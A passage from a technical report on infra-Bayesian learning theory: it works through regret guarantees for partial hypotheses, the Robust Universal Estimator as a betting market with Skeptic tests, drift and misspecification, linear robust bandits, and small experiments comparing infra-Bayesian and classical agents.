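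The *inaccuracy bound* β limits the total distance between the forecasts and a true hypothesis. To see how it limits the first gap, let G be the gap in some round and set ε² = β/T, where T is the number of rounds. A weight of 1 on the hypothesis, or of ε²/D if D exceeds ε², satisfies the constraint in the coefficient. The weight times G is therefore at most dec_ε(H), and so

G ≤ (1 + D/ε²) · dec_ε(H).

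Over T rounds, the terms D/ε² add up to at most β/ε² = T. The gaps therefore add up to at most 2T · dec_ε(H).

The *optimism bound* α limits how far the forecasts overestimate the rewards in total. Including the rare cases in which a bound fails, Appel and Kosoy obtain

regret ≤ 2T · dec_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ.

If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, its contribution grows like √T, ignoring the growth of β. Appel and Kosoy show that if the coefficient instead shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^q for any q less than 1.

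With exact hypotheses, accurate forecasts can't be very optimistic, so the proof doesn't need a separate optimism bound. It does need one with partial hypotheses, because accurate forecasts can still be too optimistic. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, the true hypothesis is that an action earns at least 0.7. The action earns 0.8 every time, but the forecast is always 0.9. The forecasts are perfectly accurate relative to the hypothesis, which allows 0.9, yet they overestimate the reward in every round.

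### The Robust Universal Estimator

Appel and Kosoy's Robust Universal Estimator is also a market. It has one bettor for each hypothesis and a *pessimistic* bettor, which profits when rewards fall short of the forecast. A *uniform* bettor with a negligible share of the money ensures that the forecast never gives an observation probability zero. The pessimist starts with just under half of the money, and each hypothesis's bettor starts with 1/(2|H|) of it, where |H| is the number of hypotheses.

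Suppose the agent takes an action for which the forecast is ν. For a hypothesis M, let v be the member of M's credal set nearest to ν, and let d² be the squared distance between them. If the observation is o, M's bettor multiplies its money by

√(v(o)/ν(o)) + d².

It gains on observations that M makes sufficiently more likely than the forecast does, and it doesn't bet if the forecast lies inside M's credal set.

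The estimator chooses the forecast that minimizes a weighted sum of its squared distances from the hypotheses, plus a small term for the expected reward. The weights are the bettors' current shares of the money. At the minimum, the sum's rate of change is zero as probability shifts toward any observation. Appel and Kosoy calculate that this rate equals, up to sign, the bettors' combined profit if that observation occurs. The combined profit is therefore zero whatever happens.

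The following figures are original calculations that leave out the pessimistic and uniform bettors. Suppose two bettors have equal money. One represents the hypothesis that a coin's chance of heads is in [0.1, 0.3], and the other represents the hypothesis that it is in [0.7, 0.9]. By symmetry, the forecast is 0.5. On heads, the first bettor's money is multiplied by 0.796 and the second's by 1.204. On tails, the factors are reversed. The factors average 1, so the total amount of money stays the same.

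In the repeated-bits example, each pair is one round, and q is the probability that the forecast gives to a repeat. The nearest member of the hypothesis divides its probability between 00 and 11 in the same proportion as the forecast, so the bettor doesn't bet on the free bit. When the pair repeats, the bettor's money is multiplied by 1/√q + 1 − √q. With ten hypotheses, the bettor starts with 1/20 of the money, so its share can't grow by more than a factor of 20. As long as every pair repeats, the forecast can therefore give a repeat a probability of 0.5 or less at most 5 times, 0.9 or less at most 29 times, and 0.99 or less at most 299 times. These counts add to Kosoy's 2017 theorem, which gave only the limit.

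### Accurate forecasts or a rich Skeptic

Appel and Kosoy prove that, if M is true, the inaccuracy is at most β = ln(2|H|/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Their proof also describes a bet against M. The reading that follows is this report's own derivation.

Let a Skeptic bet against M, and let b be the factor by which M's bettor multiplies its money in a given round. In that round, Skeptic multiplies her capital by

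exp(D)/b.

M's prices permit this bet. Because b is at least √(v(o)/ν(o)), 1/b is at most √(ν(o)/v(o)). By the projection lemma, with the forecast in place of the real distribution, the upper expectation of the payoff √(ν(o)/v(o)) is at most 1 − d². Averaged over the agent's draw of an action, this bound becomes 1 − D. Since (1 − D) · exp(D) is never more than 1, Skeptic's capital does not grow in expectation under any distribution that M allows, so it is a test supermartingale against M.

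When the factors for all rounds are multiplied together, b cancels:

Skeptic's capital × growth of M's bettor = exp(sum of D over all rounds).

This has the same form as Vovk's equation for two bettors who use different probabilities. If the forecasts keep disagreeing with M, the right side grows, so at least one term on the left must grow too. M's bettor gets rich at the forecast's prices if the observations favor M, and Skeptic gets rich at M's prices if they favor the forecast.

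But the market keeps the capital of M's bettor from growing by more than a factor of 2|H|. Skeptic's capital is therefore at least exp(sum of D)/(2|H|). Either it reaches 1/δ, or the sum of D stays below ln(2|H|/δ), which is the inaccuracy bound. The argument up to here doesn't assume that M is true. If M is true, then by Ville's inequality the probability that Skeptic's capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

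The proof in the paper's appendix uses the same steps. Appel and Kosoy show that the expected value of 1/b is at most 1 − D, then apply a general martingale inequality. They use the truth of M only to say that the environment's distribution belongs to M's credal set. Ville's inequality gives a bound that holds in all rounds at once, which is slightly more than they state.

The same calculation lets us interpret step 4 of E2D as a betting test. The algorithm drops a hypothesis when its total distance from the forecasts exceeds ln(2|H|/δ). By then Skeptic, betting against that hypothesis with a strategy fixed in advance, has multiplied her capital by more than 1/δ. The agent can compute Skeptic's capital itself, because it depends only on the agent's own forecasts, action probabilities and observations.

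For the repeated bits, suppose the forecast gives a repeat a probability of 0.99 and the pair then fails to repeat. The hypothesis's bettor keeps 0.5 percent of its money, and Skeptic multiplies hers by about 200. Other Skeptics could have won more, because tickets on a failure are free.

### The pessimistic bettor

The pessimist bets that rewards will be lower than forecast. In each round it multiplies its money by

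1 + η(forecast reward − actual reward),

where η = √(ln 2/T) when there are at least three rounds. Because it starts with almost half of the money, it can never do much more than double it. The logarithms of its factors therefore add up to at most about ln 2.

For x between −1/2 and 1/2, ln(1 + x) is at least x − x². Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each x² is at most η². This gives

η · (total overestimate) ≤ ln 2 + Tη²,

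and after dividing by η,

total overestimate ≤ 2√(T ln 2) ≈ 1.67√T.

The overestimate here is the forecast reward for the action taken minus the reward that followed. The bound holds on every sequence of actions and observations, even if no hypothesis is true and the environment has no probabilities. Over a million rounds, the total overestimate is at most about 1,670.

This also covers the action that earns 0.8 when the forecasts are 0.9. If there are a million rounds, the pessimist multiplies its money by about 1.00008 each round and would double it after about 8,300 rounds, so the forecasts have to come down before then.

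Appel and Kosoy's optimism bound is √T · (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))). The extra term, √(2 ln(1/δ)), arises because they define regret using expected rewards. To go from actual to expected rewards, they use Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a sum of random deviations is likely to be from zero. This is the only step in deriving the optimism bound that involves chance, and the appendix notes that it works for every environment.

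### The guarantee in betting terms

These bounds can be combined without assuming a true hypothesis. By an original derivation, the following holds in *any* environment, with probability at least 1 − δ over the agent's draws, for every hypothesis M in the class at once. Either the Skeptic described above has multiplied her capital against M by at least 1/δ, or

total reward ≥ T · max f^M − 2T · dec_ε(H) − √(T ln(1/δ)/2) − 2√(T ln 2).

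In other words, either the agent earns about what M guarantees, or it refutes M with its own observations.

The table gives approximate figures for the ticket example, with a million rounds, δ = 0.01 and the hypothesis that the chance of heads is in [0.4, 0.6]. The maximin value over all rounds is 400,000.

| Part of the shortfall | Limit | What the limit requires |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin value minus average forecast reward under p | 6,800 | Skeptic's capital below 100 |
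| Average forecast reward minus forecast for the action drawn | 1,500 | Draws that follow p |
| Forecast for the action drawn minus actual reward | 1,700 | Nothing |

Therefore, with 99 percent probability over the agent's own random draws, either the agent collects at least 390,000 or Skeptic multiplies her capital by at least 100.

Adding the premise that M is true recovers the usual kind of guarantee. Ville's inequality then makes Skeptic's success improbable, so the bound on reward holds with high probability. Someone who doubts that environments have actual probabilities can keep the version with two alternatives (either Skeptic succeeds or the bound holds), in which only the agent's draws are random.

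Some Skeptic with this property had to exist. Suppose that an agent falls short of its guarantee with probability at most δ in every environment M allows. The shortfall then has an upper probability of at most δ, so for a round-by-round hypothesis and a finite number of rounds, Skeptic has a strategy that multiplies her capital by 1/δ whenever the shortfall occurs. Any guarantee of this form therefore has a betting version. But this general argument doesn't provide a practical strategy, because Skeptic would have to work backward through every possible history to find one. The proof, by contrast, gives a Skeptic whose bets the agent calculates anyway when it updates its forecasts.

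### The agent's own draws

The betting version still assumes that the agent's actions follow the probabilities p that it chose. The gap in the second row of the table depends on this assumption, and so do Skeptic's bets, since she sets her stakes before the agent draws an action. It is much weaker than an assumption about the environment, because the agent builds its own randomizing device and can test it.

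It can fail if the environment can predict the draws. For example, an opponent who knew the seed of the agent's random number generator could choose the observations so that the forecast for an action is lowest just when the agent is about to draw it. The agent would then do worse than the average under p, even though a record of its draws alone might look perfectly random.

### Actions the agent never tries

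Under Appel and Kosoy's definition, a true hypothesis must be right about every action after every history. Another original derivation shows that the guarantee holds under a weaker condition. Suppose that M is right about every action the agent might take after every history that might occur, but wrong about some others. Consider a second environment that behaves like the first for those actions and histories and obeys M everywhere else. M is true in the second environment, so the guarantee applies there. The agent's experience, and therefore its reward, is the same in both environments, so the guarantee also holds in the first.

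This doesn't allow the agent to ignore untried actions. Suppose that under M some action always earns 0.9, when in fact no action earns more than 0.3. An agent that never tried that action would collect at most 0.3 per round, so its regret in the imagined second environment would be at least 0.6 per round. An agent with low regret for M therefore has to try the action, which gives Skeptic the evidence she needs. A hypothesis with a high maximin value can go untested only if the agent already earns about that much in other ways.

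An error in the other direction can go unnoticed forever. Suppose the agent's only hypothesis is that the ticket's chance of heads is in [0.1, 0.2], while the real chance is 0.55. The agent takes the sure 0.3 in every round and never sees a toss. It earns the hypothesis's maximin value and has no regret. No Skeptic can win anything, because there are no observed tosses to bet on. Yet the hypothesis is false by membership, and the agent earns an average of 0.25 less per round than it would by taking the ticket.

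The same applies to Kosoy's doctor. If her hypothesis is too pessimistic about the full dose and no other hypothesis in her class is more optimistic, she may never prescribe it. Her regret stays low, but this gives a colleague no reason to trust the hypothesis's predictions about the full dose. A colleague who cares about a different symptom, for which the full dose might be best, would need evidence which the first doctor had no reason to collect.

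## What happens to the guarantee when no hypothesis is true

A regret guarantee covers only environments that belong to some hypothesis in the learner's class. When the environment lies outside every hypothesis, the loss in practice depends on how far outside it lies and for how long. Small errors often reduce reward only slightly, even when they are enough for a Skeptic to refute the hypothesis.

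### Reward lost under drift

Suppose a hypothesis puts the chance that a ticket pays 1 at 0.4 or more in every round. An agent that always takes the ticket should then collect at least 400,000 on average in a million rounds. But suppose the real chance in round t is 0.4 − 0.3/t. This is the earlier drifting coin with heads and tails exchanged, so the hypothesis is false in every round but no Skeptic can become infinitely rich against it. The expected shortfall is 0.3 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), or about 0.3 ln T. After a million rounds it is only 4.3. (This and the other figures for the ticket are original calculations.)

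If the real chance is 0.4 − 0.3/√t, a well-informed Skeptic eventually becomes infinitely rich, but the expected shortfall is only about 0.6√T, or 600 after a million rounds. The number of winning tickets varies by about 490 (one standard deviation) from luck alone. In the earlier example, where a learner chose between such a ticket and a sure 0.3, the proven limit on the learner's shortfall was about 10,000, even with a true hypothesis.

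A general inequality relates the two criteria. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so if the environment's distribution is at Hellinger distance d from a credal set, the expected reward is at most √2 · d below the set's guarantee. If the squared distances over T rounds add up to S, the total shortfall from always taking the hypothesis's best action is therefore at most √(2ST). For a hypothesis that survives every bettor, S stays bounded as T grows, so the total shortfall is at most a constant multiple of √T, which is the usual order of a good regret bound.

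The converse fails because refutation can be far stricter than a regret bound requires. Suppose the hypothesis is that the second bit of each pair always repeats the first, but it fails to do so once in 10,000 pairs. The first failure makes a Skeptic arbitrarily rich. But an agent that always predicts a repeat, and earns 1 for each correct prediction, still collects about 999,900 in a million pairs.

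These agents follow the hypothesis, whereas a learner might drop it. The betting version of the guarantee helps here because it holds unless a particular Skeptic multiplies her capital by 1/δ, so it is enough to show that she is unlikely to do this in the drifting environment. The earlier χ² bound limits her chance of a K-fold gain to √(X/K). For the faster drift toward 0.4, X never exceeds 1.74. For the slower drift, X grows with time and reaches about 200 after a million rounds. The table uses δ = 1/1,000,000, so the guarantee can fail only if her capital grows a millionfold.

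| Real chance in round t | Expected shortfall after a million rounds | Can a Skeptic eventually become infinitely rich? | Limit on the chance of a millionfold gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | No | 0.0001% |
| 0.4 − 0.3/t | 4.3 | No | 0.13% |
| 0.4 − 0.3/√t | 600 | Yes | 1.4% |

With this δ, the learner collects at least about 385,000 with a probability of more than 98 percent in all three environments. With δ = 0.01 and a true hypothesis, the figure was 390,000. A learner can protect itself against slow drift by requiring much stronger evidence before it drops a hypothesis, and in this example this lowers its guarantee by only about 5,000.

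### Constant errors and wider sets

Playing more rounds doesn't help if the error never shrinks. If the ticket's real chance is always 0.39, the agent falls short of the guarantee by 0.01 per round on average, or 10,000 over a million rounds. A Skeptic needs only about 14,000 tosses to multiply her capital by 20, and it keeps growing exponentially. The ticket is still much better than a sure 0.3.

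When no hypothesis is true, E2D can drop all of them. In the example, once the forecasts have settled near 0.39, about 115,000 more tickets are enough for it to drop the hypothesis [0.4, 0.6] (at δ = 0.01). It will have dropped the other hypothesis, [0.1, 0.2], long before then. The rule for choosing actions then has no hypothesis to compare with the forecast, so it permits any choice, including the sure 0.3.

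One remedy is to widen the hypothesis. Widening a hypothesis M by a width e means allowing every distribution within Hellinger distance e of M's credal set for the chosen action. The result is still a credal set, because the squared distance to a convex set is a convex function. If the environment is never more than e away from M, the widened hypothesis is true. But its guarantee may be lower, because it is the worst case over a larger set. For the ticket, a width of about 0.007 lowers the bottom of the interval to 0.39, and the guarantee falls by 0.01 per round, which is the amount the agent actually loses.

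Appel and Kosoy use widened hypotheses for another purpose. Their estimator needs a finite list of hypotheses, but many useful classes are infinite. They therefore choose N representatives such that every hypothesis in the class is within e of one of them, and widen each representative by e. If some hypothesis in the class is true, its widened representative contains it and is also true. The forecasts' total squared distance from the original true hypothesis is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

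2 ln(2N/δ) + 8Te².

Using more representatives can make e arbitrarily small. If e² is proportional to 1/T, the second term stays constant and N appears only through its logarithm.

When e comes from a real error in the hypotheses, the learner can't reduce it. The following is an original derivation. Suppose the class is finite and the environment always stays within e of a hypothesis M. The learner runs the estimator on the widened hypotheses but still aims for M's original guarantee. The bound above applies with N equal to the number of hypotheses, |H|. E2D's parameter ε, whose square is this bound divided by T, then satisfies

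ε² = 8e² + 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/T.

As T grows, ε approaches √8 · e instead of zero. If the decision-estimation coefficient is at most Cε for some constant C, its contribution to regret, 2T · Cε, is at most

5.7 · C · e · T + 2C√(2T ln(2|H|/δ)).

The other terms don't change, because the optimism bound holds in every environment. The regret therefore grows in proportion to T, at a rate set by the size of the error.

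For the ticket with a real chance of 0.39, C is about 1.4 and the linear term is about 57,000 in a million rounds, although the error itself causes a loss of only 10,000. (The constant 8 allows for the distance between a hypothesis and its representative. A finite class without representatives needs a constant of only 2, which halves the linear term.) Putting the widened hypothesis itself in the class is better, because the learner then has ordinary regret relative to a guarantee of 0.39.

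The learner doesn't need to know e in advance, because it can include each hypothesis at several widths. Its regret is then low relative to the narrowest true version. In the ticket example, using ten widths for each of the two hypotheses raises the largest part of the limit on regret from about 6,800 to about 8,000.

Appel and Kosoy criticize the older approach to environments outside the class, which also uses a linear error term. Here, however, e is the distance to a set, so an error counts only if it concerns something the hypothesis constrains. Suppose the free bits in the repeated-bits example are 1 nine times out of ten. A complete model that treats them as fair tosses is then at a Hellinger distance of 0.32 from the environment. At that distance, the general inequality would allow a loss of 0.46 per round, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless. The partial hypothesis is at distance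 zero because it leaves those bits free.

### Linear robust bandits

A learner with only a few actions can do without hypotheses. Kosoy describes the theory of adversarial bandits, in which rewards may depend on the history in any way and the learner competes with the best single action. With k actions, the best possible regret after T rounds is of order √(kT). Such a learner would also do well with the drifting ticket, since it compares the two options by what they actually pay.

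This doesn't work if there are too many actions to try. Kosoy and Pathak point out that if a learner competes with the best of a class of strategies without assumptions about the environment, its regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies. For infinite classes, impossibility results are easy to prove. A hypothesis helps because it connects the results of different actions, so the learner can try a few and learn about the rest.

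In October 2026, they studied the computational cost of learning with such hypotheses. In their *linear robust bandits*, an action is a point x in a ball of some dimension, the outcome is a point y in another ball, and the reward is a linear function of both. A hypothesis consists of linear equations between the action and the *expected* outcome,

Cy + Bx + d = 0,

where C and B are matrices and d is a vector. Its credal set contains every distribution over outcomes whose mean satisfies the equations. For example, an equation could fix the sum of two quantities for each action but leave open how the sum divides between them. A further condition keeps the solutions of the equations from being nearly tangent to the outcome ball, where small errors in the equations would change the set of allowed means too much.

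Their first learner estimates which combinations of action and mean outcome are possible, and represents its estimate by an ellipsoid. It works in blocks of n rounds:

1. If the ellipsoid allows no mean outcome at all for some action, the learner chooses that action. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the highest worst-case reward over the means the ellipsoid allows.
2. It repeats the action for n rounds and averages the outcomes.
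3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only like ln n. The learner may lose order n in a block that causes an enlargement. In any other full block, the average was among the outcomes the learner had allowed for. Averages over n rounds have errors of order 1/√n, so the learner loses at most about √n in each of these blocks, and there are at most T/n of them. Ignoring logarithms, the total regret is therefore of order n + T/√n. This is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), which makes the regret of order T^(2/3) too. For a million rounds, this means about a hundred blocks of 10,000 rounds.

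The second learner can end a block early when the outcomes are surprising. It considers every outcome in the ball but adds a penalty to the reward that grows with the outcome's distance from what it has seen so far. It chooses the action with the highest worst-case sum of reward and penalty, and starts a new block as soon as the accumulated penalty reaches a threshold, so larger surprises end the block sooner. This reduces the regret to order √T, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on the √T rate, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case in which regret of that order is unavoidable.

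Both learners run in polynomial time. The difficult step is choosing the action, which requires maximizing a worst case. Kosoy and Pathak turn the inner minimization into a maximization. This leaves a single optimization problem with a fixed number of quadratic constraints, which a known algorithm solves efficiently. They disclose that GPT-6 Astra found the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T and that AI models drafted the appendix proofs from their notes.

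The constants are large. With two-dimensional actions and outcomes, rewards in a range of width 1 and the most favorable geometry, the explicit bound for the second learner falls below the trivial limit of 1 per round only after tens of billions of rounds. This figure is an original calculation using the paper's choice of δ. The learner may do much better than its bound, but the paper reports no experiments.

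Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. This happens if:

- the outcomes form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball;
- the actions form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces;
- the equations also contain products of the action and the outcome.

In all three cases, finding the best action is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where this planning step is easy but learning is hard. The result for simplexes is the most troubling, since the probability distributions over finitely many outcomes form a simplex. So although membership may be easier to satisfy than ordinary realizability, a learner still needs hypotheses of a special form to use it efficiently.

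### Hypotheses too narrow to be true

The ellipsoid in these learners starts small and often excludes outcomes the true hypothesis allows. Kosoy and Pathak remark that if the adversary's choices stay in a smaller subspace, the learner can't distinguish that subspace from the true one, but it doesn't need to learn directions the adversary never uses.

In the earlier traffic example, suppose everyone has gone to the beach so far, and the controller assumes that they always will. This narrower hypothesis is false if people would choose the cinema after some other history, such as a week of rain. Acting on it gives an average waiting time of 10.8 on beach days and 18.1 on cinema days, whereas the true hypothesis guarantees 13.0. The narrower hypothesis does better than that guarantee if fewer than 30 percent of days are cinema days (a calculation made for this report).

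A narrow hypothesis is risky if the agent never revises it. Kosoy and Pathak's learners can use one because they enlarge it when the outcomes disagree with it, and they need only a limited number of enlargements. Their regret bound still assumes that the environment satisfies some hypothesis in the class, which limits how far the enlargements can go. But the bound holds even if the hypothesis the learner acts on in a given round is false.

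### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, from May 2026, compares infra-Bayesian and classical agents on four problems.

The first test checked the code on four ordinary two-armed bandits. Both agents had the same hypotheses and prior, with no imprecision, and they made exactly the same choices.

In the second, each arm's chance of paying 1 could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees 0.4 on average. Each comparison Bayesian agent was certain of one corner of the allowed region, so some pulled the first arm and risked earning only 0.3. This is a weak baseline. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region would also choose the second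 arm.

In the third problem, Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts 10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and an open box always contains 1. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It took only the closed box when the accuracy was above 55 percent, which is the best policy.

The fourth was the trap bandit, the earlier experiment with an occasional loss of 1,000. When 99 percent of worlds had the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered such a loss in 4 percent of runs. A Bayesian agent that gave traps a probability of 1 percent suffered one in 65 percent of runs. But a Bayesian agent with the correct prior had the same loss rate and median regret as the infra-Bayesian agent.

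The regret figures given earlier fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to regret on average and each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4. If so, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 in mostly safe worlds means that it pulled the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds. Always avoiding the higher-reward arm and always pulling it lead to the same average regret when 4 percent of worlds have the trap. When fewer worlds have it, always avoiding that arm leads to more regret.

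In all four problems, the true environment was among those the infra-Bayesian agent modeled. The misspecified Bayesian had a bad prior, but its hypotheses also included worlds with the trap. The experiments therefore test wrong or missing probabilities over the hypotheses, not the case where every hypothesis is false. They also cover only small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The paper notes that its regret bounds are still linear in the number of rounds.

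Suppose the second problem is changed so that the first arm's chance of paying is 0.3 and the second's is 0.2. The hypothesis is then false, because it puts the second arm's chance at 0.4 or more. An agent that treats the intervals as certain keeps pulling the second arm and earns half of what its hypothesis guarantees, however long it plays. A Skeptic who guesses that the real chance is 0.2 and bets against the second arm's interval would multiply her capital by 20 in about 33 rounds. The agent sees the same rewards as the Skeptic, so it could run this test itself and switch to a wider hypothesis if the current one fails.
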